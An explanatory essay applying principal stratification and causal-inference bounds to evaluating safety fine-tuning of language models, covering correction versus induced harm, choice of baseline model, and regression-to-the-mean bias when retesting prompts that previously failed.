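# Measuring whether safety fine-tuning removes harmful behaviour where it would otherwise occur: principal stratification and bounds

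## What the question asks and the quantities it needs

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon. The usual check is to give the model a set of test requests before and after the training, grade the answers, and compare the shares that are harmful. This comparison gives only an average, so it doesn't show whether the training corrected the answers that would have been harmful, or whether requests that had drawn harmless answers now draw harmful ones. Statisticians faced the same problem in medical trials and addressed it with principal stratification, which sorts cases by what would happen to each one with and without the treatment. No published study appears to have applied the whole method to a safety-tuned model, so its application here relies on general theorems and on measurements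 of language models made for other reasons.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 test requests (20%) before safety fine-tuning and to 50 (5%) after. Two different changes could have produced these rates. Fine-tuning could have made 150 of the 200 harmful answers harmless and changed nothing else, or it could have made all 200 harmless and made 50 previously harmless answers harmful. A developer would want to know which happened, because in the second case fine-tuning introduced new harmful behaviour.

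### How one request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations twenty tokens long, so two runs on the same request can diverge early, with one ending in a refusal and the other in compliance.

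The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. Fixing its state, along with the model's weights, the input, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, produces the same output every time. Hydari and Iqbal note that on a managed service, setting a seed is usually not enough to reproduce an output, because the provider's batching and low-level numerical routines can shift the probabilities slightly before any draw.

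So a prompt generally has a harm rate rather than a yes-or-no outcome. We write p0(x) for the share of answers to prompt x that are harmful under the untreated model, meaning the model without the safety fine-tuning under study, and p1(x) for the share under the safety-tuned model. The overall rates p0 and p1, here 0.20 and 0.05, average these over the test set. People who write prompts for a living have to deal with variation between answers when they compare models. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how they do so, one participant complained that any single output from one model could equally have come from another. A second had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to catch rare behaviour.

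Fine-tuning changes these probabilities. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning uses data that favours harmless answers.

### Potential outcomes

A unit is the thing that is harmful or not under each model. For now, a unit is one answer. Y(0) is 1 if the unit is harmful under the untreated model and 0 if it is not, and Y(1) is the same for the safety-tuned model. These are the unit's potential outcomes, a notation that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. The effect of safety fine-tuning on the unit is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the training removed harm, +1 if it created harm and 0 if it did neither.

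We can observe a unit's response to the treatment or to the control, but not both, so we can never observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. The "scientific" way assumes that units are stable. For example, someone who flicks a light switch believes they know what the room would have looked like otherwise, because lights do not normally go on and off by themselves. That belief would be much less justified if the light had been flickering all evening. The "statistical" way estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, using the fact that the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the earlier example, the average effect is 0.05 − 0.20, a fall of 15 percentage points.

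Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can run the software twice and send the same request to both models, but if the models sample their answers, this doesn't reveal both potential outcomes for a single unit. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a similar example. A man has a headache, takes no aspirin, and still has it; later he takes aspirin and it goes away. The man before and the man after are two different units with four potential outcomes between them. He has seen only two of these, and the headache might have gone away without the aspirin. Likewise, a language model's second answer is a new draw, and even the untreated model might have answered differently if asked again.

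Repeated sampling helps with part of this. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a prompt as having a distribution of counterfactual outputs, which one can estimate by running the model many times. Enough runs of both models give accurate estimates of p0(x) and p1(x), but they don't show which harmless answer would have replaced a particular harmful one. Pairing the answers requires a coupling, a rule that links the two models' random draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) develops a coupling in which both models generate from the same source of randomness. The pairing then depends on which coupling the evaluator chooses.

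### The four strata

Each unit has a pair of potential outcomes, written Y(0), Y(1), and a yes-or-no harm allows four pairs.

| | Harmless under the safety-tuned model, Y(1) = 0 | Harmful under the safety-tuned model, Y(1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful under the untreated model, Y(0) = 1** | Corrected (1,0) | Persistent (1,1) |
| **Harmless under the untreated model, Y(0) = 0** | Never harmful (0,0) | Induced (0,1) |

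The top row, corrected and persistent together, is the target stratum: everything that would have been harmful without the safety fine-tuning. The correction rate is the share of it that the training makes harmless,

P(Y(1) = 0 given Y(0) = 1) = corrected / (corrected + persistent).

Here are three ways to fill in the example, all with 200 harmful answers before and 50 after.

| Corrected | Persistent | Induced | Never harmful | Correction rate |
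|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 0 | 800 | 75% |
| 175 | 25 | 25 | 775 | 87.5% |
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 750 | 100% |

As shares of all units, p0 = corrected + persistent and p1 = persistent + induced. Subtracting p0 from p1 cancels the persistent units, so p1 − p0 = induced − corrected. The 15-point fall therefore determines the difference between the corrected and induced shares, but not the size of either. Together, p0 and p1 do limit the correction rate to a range, for which general formulas exist.

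A larger test set would not help. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) includes a proof for the general case, which uses a family of models that share the same two outcome rates but differ in one free parameter, how often the two potential outcomes disagree. Changing this parameter does not change either rate, so even unlimited data could not determine its value.

Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that writing Y(0) and Y(1) as a pair is metaphysics, because nobody can observe them together. Ding partly agrees: data can never refute a claim about how the two outcomes go together if it falls within the limits set by their separate rates. But data can refute claims about each rate, so the framework still has testable consequences. For safety fine-tuning, this means that data can test claims about p0 and p1, while the correction rate requires either an extra assumption or a willingness to accept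 a range.

### Why sort by the pair and not by what one sees

Constantine Frangakis and Rubin coined the term principal stratification in 2002. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* (2018) trace the basic idea to a 1986 paper by James Robins, and its development to work by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin in 1996 on patients who do not take the treatment they were assigned. In the 2002 definitions, which the slides also give, the basic principal stratification with respect to a variable measured after treatment divides the units into sets whose members share the same pair of potential values of that variable. Any coarser division made by joining those sets is also a principal stratification. A principal effect is a comparison of potential outcomes within one stratum of a principal stratification.

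The target stratum is a union of this sort. Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2021) report in *Principal Stratum Strategy* that questions in drug development are often about such unions, and that their members can then be recognised in only one arm of the trial. Here too, a harmful answer from the untreated model certainly belongs to the target stratum, but a harmless answer from the safety-tuned model might have been corrected or might have been harmless anyway, and we can't tell which from its text.

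The strata are still useful because treatment does not move a unit from one to another. The pair already lists the unit's outcome under each model, and running the safety-tuned model only determines which outcome we observe. We can therefore treat the pair as a characteristic the unit had before treatment, like a patient's age. We can't treat observed output this way, because the training is meant to change it. The 200 harmful answers before training come from the corrected and persistent units, while the 50 after training come from the persistent and induced units. Anyone who compares the two sets of answers, for example to find out whether the remaining harmful answers are milder, is comparing different groups of units.

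*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses an invented drug trial to show how badly such a comparison can mislead. The outcome is quality of life, which only survivors have. In the trial's population, 20% of patients live whether or not they get the drug, 40% live only with it, 20% live only without it, and 20% die either way. Among those who live regardless, the drug raises the average score from 700 to 900. Yet the treated survivors average 700 and the untreated survivors 750, so the drug looks harmful. The treated average is low because it includes the 40% who live only with the drug, who are sicker and score 600.

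### What is true by definition, and what is not

In Rubin's trial one variable, survival, defines the strata and another, quality of life, is the outcome. For safety fine-tuning, harm can play both roles. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) also defines strata by the potential values of the outcome itself, in order to judge whether decisions treat groups fairly. But when harm plays both roles and is recorded as yes or no, the claim that safety fine-tuning "reduces harm only where it would otherwise occur" is true by definition, and would hold even if the fine-tuned model were replaced by an unrelated one picked at random. This is because a reduction is a move from Y(0) = 1 to Y(1) = 0, which is impossible where Y(0) = 0. In the target stratum, where Y(0) = 1, the effect can only be −1 or 0, so its average is the correction rate with a minus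 sign. Outside that stratum the effect can only be 0 or +1.

What remains after that are three questions that evidence could answer either way.

In the example, the training corrects between three quarters and all of the target stratum, though the definitions themselves would equally allow a correction rate of zero.

Does the training cause harm where there would otherwise be none? The word "only" in the developer's sentence implies that it does not, if "only" means that the training's effect is confined to the target stratum. The relevant share is P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0), which is zero in the first row of the example and 50 out of 800, or 6.25%, in the last.

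Another question is whether fine-tuning changes some other outcome, most obviously refusal, in cases where the harmful behaviour would not have occurred without it. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process. Refusal is not part of the pair that defines the strata, so this question has the same form as the medical ones, and its answer is the average change in refusals among units with Y(0) = 0. Bornkamp and colleagues describe a closely related question from a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug siponimod, which was whether the drug slowed disability in patients who would have had no relapse on either the drug or the placebo. The investigators could not simply compare the patients without relapses in each arm, because the drug itself prevents relapses.

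All three questions need a decision about what the unit is, and the decision affects both what the answers mean and what anyone can observe. There are three candidates:

- one generation, a single answer to a single request on one set of random draws;
- one prompt, which counts as harmful under a model if its answers meet some stated rule, such as a harm rate above a threshold;
- one training run, which counts as harmful if the model that comes out of it shows the behaviour.

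### Which model counts as untreated

Y(0) also depends on what the safety-tuned model is compared with. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Here, "no safety fine-tuning" can mean either the checkpoint (the copy of the model saved just before safety fine-tuning began) or a model that went through the same further training without the safety data.

The two meanings coincide when safety fine-tuning is a separate last stage that uses only safety data, but often it is not. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two strategies, one of which uses a safety dataset together with the data that teach the model a new skill. The checkpoint from before that training has seen neither, so comparing with it attributes the effects of both to the safety data, the same mistake as in the aspirin example. The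 error can go in either direction, but it may well hide part of the benefit, since fine-tuning for a skill can make a model less safe. Suppose the checkpoint is harmful on 20% of requests, the same training without safety data would have raised that to 30%, and training with safety data gives 5%. The fall is then 15 points relative to the checkpoint and 25 points relative to training without safety data. The target stratum also changes, from 200 units to 300, so the two correction rates would describe different sets of cases.

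When other training comes after the safety stage, the second meaning calls for a model that skipped the safety stage and went through all the rest. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage by comparison with a counterfactual model that omits that stage's updates and keeps all the others. Training this model in full takes a lot of compute, so they approximate its behaviour from the record of the original run. The checkpoint needs no extra training and is the right comparison for someone choosing between two saved models, but measuring what the safety data did requires the model that skipped only the safety stage.

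## The case for comparing average harm rates only

Once an evaluator has chosen which two models to compare, they could report only p0, p1 and the same rates for each type of request. Someone deciding whether to release the safety-tuned model mainly needs to know how much harm it will do. The rates are enough for that, and they require no claim about how the other model would have answered a particular request.

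### What the rates settle

Rates by type of request are useful because a test set rarely has the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose half of the 1,000 test requests concern weapons, and fine-tuning lowers their harm rate from 30% to 8%. The other half ask for insults, and their rate falls from 10% to 2%. The overall rates are then 20% and 5%, as before. If only 1% of real requests concern weapons and the rest ask for insults, the expected rates in deployment are 10.2% before fine-tuning and about 2.1% after, or about 2,060 harmful answers per 100,000 requests instead of 10,200. This calculation assumes that the rate within each type carries over to real use, but it does not use the principal strata.

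Suppose a developer wants as few harmful answers as possible and considers each one equally bad. On the test requests, the safety-tuned model gives 150 fewer harmful answers than the original model. This developer has no reason to care whether fine-tuning corrected 150 and induced none or corrected 200 and induced 50, because each induced harm cancels one corrected harm. Knowing the strata therefore wouldn't change their decision, even if fine-tuning also makes the model less helpful. They should release the model if they consider the loss of helpfulness as bad as 100 harmful answers, but not if they consider it as bad as 160.

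A little algebra shows how far this extends. Let s be the persistent share, the one number that the rates leave open. The corrected share is then p0 − s, the induced share is p1 − s, and the never-harmful share is 1 − p0 − p1 + s. Let g be the value of fine-tuning to a unit in each stratum. In the average gain, the coefficient of s is

g(persistent) + g(never harmful) − g(corrected) − g(induced).

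When this quantity is zero, s drops out and the harm rates determine the average gain. It is zero if all harms are equally bad, because the four values are then 0, 0, +1 and −1. Ang Li and Judea Pearl call this condition gain equality, and Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) discuss it in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*.

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) gives a more general result about loss functions that score a decision using all of its potential outcomes, including those that did not happen. Without further assumptions, experimental data can determine the difference in expected loss between two decisions only if the loss function is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. When there are just two options, such as releasing a model or not, any such loss function ranks them the same way as some ordinary loss function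 that uses only the outcome that occurs. So if an experiment can determine the difference in expected loss between releasing and not releasing, it needs to measure only the harm rates.

### Groups that nobody can list

In *Principal Stratification — a Goal or a Tool?* (2011), Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, identified four ways researchers use strata: to classify units by how they respond, to approximate or bound an effect in the whole population, to define the real subject of a research question, and to restrict research to questions about strata. He accepted the first three but objected to the restriction because "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions". One of his examples is the effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education other than through the father's education. Principal stratification defines this direct effect only for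 families where the income made no difference to the father's education, so it leaves out every family where the income affected the child's education both directly and through the father's.

A developer faces the same question of whether one cares about the correction rate itself or uses it as a stand-in for how much harm the model will do. If it is a stand-in, p1 is the better measure, because the correction rate in the running example can vary while the number of harmful answers stays at 50.

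Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, went further than Pearl. They think most principal strata are merely assumed to exist, like the can opener that a stranded mathematician imagines to open his tinned tuna in the joke behind their title. In their view, a stratum is meaningful only if something we could measure before treatment determines how each unit will respond. An economist's perfectly rational patient might meet this condition, since his preferences would determine whether he takes a prescribed drug. A psychologist's subjects often don't do what they say they would, so in this view it makes no sense to ask which stratum they belong to. A language model that samples its answers is more like the psychologist's subjects, at least unless the evaluator fixes the random draws.

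Others have replied to this. Greenland (2005), in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, had already called Dawid a moderate whose own methods are "isomorphic to counterfactuals", which would make the dispute mostly about labels and emphasis. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) accepts Dawid's point that the world may not be deterministic and defines counterfactuals without assuming that it is. These replies defend the meaning of counterfactual statements but don't help anyone find out which stratum a unit is in.

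Janvin, Young and colleagues (2023) focus on that practical problem in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*. In a trial they discuss, intensive blood pressure treatment led to more episodes of kidney injury but fewer deaths. Patients who live longer have more time to develop kidney injuries, so one might want to know the treatment's effect on kidney injury among patients who would survive under either treatment. Janvin and colleagues object that nobody knows who these patients are, and that there may be few or none of them, which makes it unclear how the effect should inform a decision. Estimating the effect also requires assumptions that link outcomes under the two treatments, and no real experiment could disprove those assumptions.

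The objection about size matters less for the target stratum in safety fine-tuning, because its share is p0, but the induced stratum could well be empty.

Not knowing which units belong to a stratum also makes it hard to check a decision afterwards. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that patients will almost never learn their stratum, so nobody can directly observe how well a policy based on strata turned out. By contrast, a developer who predicts a 5% harm rate can check the prediction by grading a sample of answers after release.

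### Whether averages miss harm

Pearl doesn't object to counterfactuals as such, and he and Scott Mueller later argued that good treatment decisions need them. Their main example is an imaginary treatment for a deadly disease, which lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a randomised trial. By combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, Mueller and Pearl worked out that 21% of men would die with it and live without it, which the trial's average doesn't show.

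Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, found the same harm using averages. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among men who would not. The second group must be 30% of all men to produce the trial's average, so the added deaths in that group amount to 21% of all men. Their calculation also shows which men should avoid the treatment. They then proved that, with data of this kind, an analysis using strata detects harm exactly when a comparison of averages finds it in at least one of the two groups.

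The same logic applies to harm rates by type of request. If p1(x) is higher than p0(x) for some type x, fine-tuning must have induced harm there, and the evaluator can see this without using strata. If the rate doesn't rise for any type, no analysis of these rates can prove that fine-tuning induced harm.

But failing to prove harm doesn't show that there was none. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines an online test in which half the users click under both the old and the new version of a product. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. If each user's two responses were independent coin flips, the change would make a quarter of users worse off while the average effect was zero. Kallus argues that nobody can call such a change harmless, and derives bounds on the share of users who could be worse off.

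Sarvet and Stensrud consider a similar case from the doctor's side. A doctor who picks one of two treatments with equal average results may have met the standard of due care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. I don't see a contradiction with Kallus's account of what happens to people, because Sarvet and Stensrud are describing what a doctor can be blamed for.

A developer can rely on the second argument if they claim only that the new model is safer on average. Average rates don't establish that fine-tuning did no harm elsewhere, which is a claim about the induced stratum.

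### When the stratum is the question

The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to principal strata in a panel discussion on clinical trials, published by Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel (2019) as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. "You have no idea who those individuals are," he said, and no idea who they will be in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied with an HIV vaccine trial he had worked on. The researchers thought the vaccine was unlikely to prevent infection but might keep viral load low in people who caught the virus, perhaps low enough that they would need no medication. They therefore wanted to know its effect on viral load in people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. Mehrotra said that principal stratification was the only strategy that fitted this question.

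Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, had given Pearl a similar answer, also from HIV vaccine research. The closest question about safety fine-tuning is whether answers have become less severe on prompts where both models would answer harmfully.

Tchetgen Tchetgen then conceded that such analyses help explain results and decide what to investigate next, but he still didn't want regulators to base policy on them. Another speaker, Daniel Scharfstein, worried that if one company gets a drug approved on the basis of a stratum effect, the next will ask for the same treatment, even though the assumptions can be so strong that the evidence is no better than that of an observational study. Regulators would run the same risk if they accepted a correction rate as proof of safety when the developer had relied on assumptions to reach a single number.

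### A decision that depends on the strata

Suppose a developer thinks a harm induced by fine-tuning is w times as bad as a harm left in place. One reason might be that users may have stopped checking answers to requests the old model handled safely, so a new harmful answer there is more likely to do damage. The net gain from fine-tuning is then the number of harmful answers it corrected minus w times the number of harmful answers it induced.

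| Corrected | Induced | Net gain, w = 1 | Net gain, w = 2 | Net gain, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 175 | 25 | 150 | 125 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 100 | −50 |

With w = 1, this is the earlier decision. With w = 2, the gain varies, but the developer should release the model in every case. With w = 5, the right choice depends on the strata and can't be determined from p0 and p1. Keeping the old model in the last case would mean accepting 200 harmful answers instead of 50. Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about medicine, where in general more people die under a policy that weighs the strata like this than under one that minimises deaths.

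Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue in *Russian roulette* that this kind of weighting can lead to absurd advice. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" them with probability 5/42. Someone who gives such a death twice the weight of a rescue would stick with the more dangerous gun.

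The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 20% to 5% on every request, and the two models' draws are independent. Out of 1,000 answers, we would expect fine-tuning to correct 190 harmful answers and induce 40. With w = 5, the net gain is 190 − 200 = −10, so the developer would reject a model that is safer on every request.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose first calculating each unit's probability of harm under both options, then applying the extra weight only if that probability rises. They contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes. The old antidote fails in the sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The failure rates are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes harms particular people whom the old one would have saved,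 so a preference for the old one is easier to understand.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the weighting in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* by applying the roulette numbers to a bail decision. Under cash bail, 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest, compared with 83% if the judge released them without it. If each defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the rearrests that the state causes by imposing bail than to those it prevents.

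*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when defined over all the potential outcomes. Circles can appear when one translates them into preferences over the outcomes that actually occur, if the translation depends on which options are available. The proof makes it harder to dismiss the weighting as irrational, but a developer who adopts it still has to find out how many harms fine-tuning induced.

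Developers can sometimes work out the number of induced harms from the harm rates for each type of request. Users can learn to trust a model with a type of request, such as tax questions, but not with one particular random draw. If the old model never gave harmful answers to tax questions and the new one does so 1% of the time, all of those harms are induced, and the developer can give them whatever weight seems right. If the old model was already harmful on 20% of such questions, the developer can't tell from the rates how many of the new model's harmful answers are induced.

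## The case for retesting prompts that failed, and the bias it brings

An evaluator can't tell from harm rates which harmful answers fine-tuning corrected, so they may try to examine those cases directly. A common way is to collect the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the untreated model, run the safety-tuned model on them, and count how many still draw one. Every collected prompt failed before, so the starting failure rate is 100%. If 14 out of 100 fail afterwards, the evaluator reports an 86% reduction.

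If the model samples its answers, much of the fall in failures can appear without any training. The fall may therefore not be a direct measurement of the correction rate, even though the collected prompts look like the target stratum.

### Tests built from earlier failures

Developers have good reasons to keep a record of failures. OpenAI's earlier tests had become too easy to show progress, so it built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI warns that error rates on these cases don't represent ordinary use.

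OpenAI also runs its earlier models on the same cases, so it doesn't start from 100%, and the results can show that a new model is worse. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant gave disallowed answers to 13.3% of the gore prompts and its successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, to 29.7%. OpenAI checked the difference with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where the two models received different grades and tests whether one model did worse on more of them than chance would explain. The increase was statistically significant, as was a smaller one for sexual content.

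Software developers call the return of an old fault a regression, and they commonly use stored failures to check for one. (Regression to the mean, discussed below, is a different concept.) For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds of testing. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Testing on known failures also takes fewer answers to find harmful behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's difficult prompts, which they call Challenging Prompts, with real use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 answers in real use, but in 15.9% of its answers to Challenging Prompts. At these rates, a thousand answers to Challenging Prompts would contain about 159 hateful ones, while a thousand answers in real use would probably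 contain none.

For rarer harms there may be no practical alternative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying ordinary conversations with a new model. The company doesn't expect this to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on targeted tests for it.

### A fall without any treatment

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts. The untreated model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time on 100 of them and 5% of the time on the other 900. An evaluator samples one answer to each prompt, keeps the prompts whose answers were harmful, and runs the untreated model on them again.

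| Type of prompt | Number | Harm rate | Expected failures on the first run | Of these, expected to fail again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often harmful | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Rarely harmful | 900 | 5% | 45 | 2.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.5% | 95 | 27.25 |

Only 27.25 of the 95 prompts, or 28.7%, are expected to fail again. The failure rate has fallen from 100% to 28.7%, an apparent reduction of 71%, although the model is the same.

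Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When we select cases because of an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to average. If a doctor enrols patients on a day when their blood pressure is unusually high, many will have a lower reading at the next visit whatever treatment they get, which is one reason trials have a placebo group. Here, 45 of the 95 prompts entered the collection because of a harmful answer that had a 5% chance of occurring.

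Now suppose fine-tuning halves the harm rate of every prompt. About 13.6 of the 95 prompts then fail again when retested, so the evaluator reports a reduction of 86%. The true relative reduction is 50%, with harmful answers falling from 9.5% to 4.75% of all answers. Retesting without any training would have produced 71 of those 86 points.

Retesting the prompts that passed the first run creates the opposite bias. Of these 905 prompts, the unchanged model would give a harmful answer to about 68 on the second run. These apparent new harms offset the 68 failures that disappeared from the collection. If fine-tuning halves every prompt's rate of harmful answers, about 34 of the prompts that passed will still fail on the second run. An evaluator who compares single answers before and after would count these as regressions, even though fine-tuning made every prompt safer.

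A significance test doesn't solve the problem if it uses the answers that determined the selection. In the rerun of the unchanged model, the answers to about 68 of the 95 selected prompts change from harmful to harmless, and none can change the other way because all started as harmful. An exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence that the model had changed.

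The size of the false reduction depends on how often prompts fail only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a capability test. It asked 18 models each simple question six times and grouped the questions into families of four close variants. To pass a family under the main score, a model must answer each variant correctly four times. On average, about half of the shortfall on this score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from those it got wrong only sometimes. Harmful answers may follow a different pattern, but this result is a reason to doubt that one failure reveals a fixed property of a prompt.

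### What one harmful answer selects

A prompt x enters the collection with probability p0(x), so a prompt that fails half the time is ten times as likely to be there as one that fails 5% of the time. If E stands for the average over all prompts in the test set, the expected harm rates on new answers to the selected prompts are

untreated model: E[p0(x)²] / E[p0(x)]

safety-tuned model: E[p0(x) p1(x)] / E[p0(x)].

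When fine-tuning halves every rate, these are 0.02725/0.095 = 28.7% and 0.013625/0.095 = 14.3%. Subtracting the first formula from 1 gives the false reduction seen when nobody changes the model:

E[p0(x)(1 − p0(x))] / E[p0(x)].

This is zero if every prompt has a harm rate of either 0 or 1, for example because the evaluator has turned off random sampling, so the model always answers a prompt the same way. The collection is then exactly the target stratum, and retesting it with the safety-tuned model, also without random sampling, gives the correction rate. At the other extreme, if every prompt had the same harm rate of 9.5%, the failure rate would fall from 100% to 9.5% on a rerun of the same model.

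The difference between the two rates on new answers is a valid causal effect. Bornkamp and colleagues explain that a causal effect must compare both treatments on a common set of units. Here both models answer the same prompts. The evaluator chose them using only the untreated model's earlier answers, so fine-tuning can't have influenced the choice. Comparing a new rate with the original 100% doesn't give a valid causal effect, because the evaluator chose only prompts that had failed.

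Investigators in clinical trials can do something similar with a run-in period, during which they observe patients before assigning treatment. They can select patients who have a particular event during this period, randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, and count new events in both groups. Bornkamp and colleagues note that an international guideline on clinical trials recommends a run-in period as a possible way to identify a target population, though they think it may suit only special situations.

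Jiang, Yang and Ding (2020), in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*, use the term "principal score" for the proportion of units with given features that belong to a stratum. If the unit is one answer and the only feature is the prompt, the principal score of the target stratum is p0(x). The contrast on new answers therefore averages the effect of fine-tuning on harm rates, weighting each prompt by its principal score.

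This effect still differs from the correction rate, which depends on how the two models' draws are coupled. If the draws were independent for each prompt, the correction rate would equal the naive 86%. If every harmful answer from the safety-tuned model were paired with a harmful one from the untreated model, the correction rate would be 50%.

### How the weights change the result

In the example, the relative reduction on new answers matched the reduction over the whole test set because fine-tuning lowered every rate by the same proportion. Usually the proportions will differ. Here are three possible effects of fine-tuning on the same 1,000 prompts.

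| Effect of fine-tuning | Harm rate on all prompts | Harm rate on selected prompts, new answers | Relative reduction on all prompts | Relative reduction on selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every rate | 9.5% → 4.75% | 28.7% → 14.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowers the 50% rates to 5% | 9.5% → 5% | 28.7% → 5% | 47% | 83% |
| Lowers the 5% rates to 0 | 9.5% → 5% | 28.7% → 26.3% | 47% | 8% |

The last two rows have the same overall benefit, but testing only the selected prompts makes the benefit in one look ten times as large as in the other. A developer who mainly wants to fix prompts that fail often may reasonably prefer to weight prompts this way, provided the report explains the weights.

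The weights also matter when comparing two models that are equally harmful but tend to fail on different prompts. Suppose a second model also has a 50% harm rate on 100 prompts and 5% on the rest, but its 100 high-risk prompts are unrelated to the first model's. On prompts selected from the first model's failures, new answers from the first model would be harmful 28.7% of the time and new answers from the second 9.5%, so the second would look 67% safer. If the evaluator had selected prompts from the second model's failures instead, the first would look 67% safer.

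In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same data and safety training and changed only the random seed of pretraining. They still found noticeable differences in which jailbreak prompts succeeded.

OpenAI acknowledges a related effect in one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. It had other models write prompts to jailbreak GPT models, and earlier GPT models refused these prompts less often than Astra did. OpenAI says this is expected because the attacks targeted earlier models. So some of Astra's advantage on this test may come from the choice of prompts, though OpenAI also reports improvements against attackers that adapt to the model they are attacking.

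Comparing results on Challenging Prompts with those in real use helps check how much the choice of prompts matters. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful content on Challenging Prompts fell by 87%, from 15.9% to 2.1%. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use fell by 53%, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 answers. The two changes were closer at the next release, when the rate rose by a factor of 2.7 on Challenging Prompts and 2.2 in real use.

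Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether the rate in real use would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases, while replaying a representative sample of conversations with the new model did so in 20. The gap was wider in the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with 7 correct predictions against 12. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts in those 13 cases were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the test prompts, so the test rate did not change.

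These comparisons are between whole releases, which differ in more than safety fine-tuning. I also would not predict how far harm will fall in deployment from the result on prompts selected because they failed.

### Selecting on some answers and scoring on others

To avoid regression to the mean, an evaluator can use one set of the untreated model's answers to select prompts and a separate set to measure its harm rate. Chang and colleagues did this in part of their study, where they tested whether the jailbreak prompts that worked best against one model also worked against another. They had 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 prompts. They used half of the first model's answers to find the 10% of prompts it refused least often, and the other half to score that model on those prompts. They describe the second half as "a fresh draw in which the same luck cannot repeat" and credit the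 approach to a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues then divided the second model's score on these prompts by the first model's. For pairs of models from the same pretraining run that differed only in the order of their later training examples, the average ratio was 0.994. If they had scored the first model on the same answers they used to select the prompts, its chance failures among those answers would have made the second model look safer than it was.

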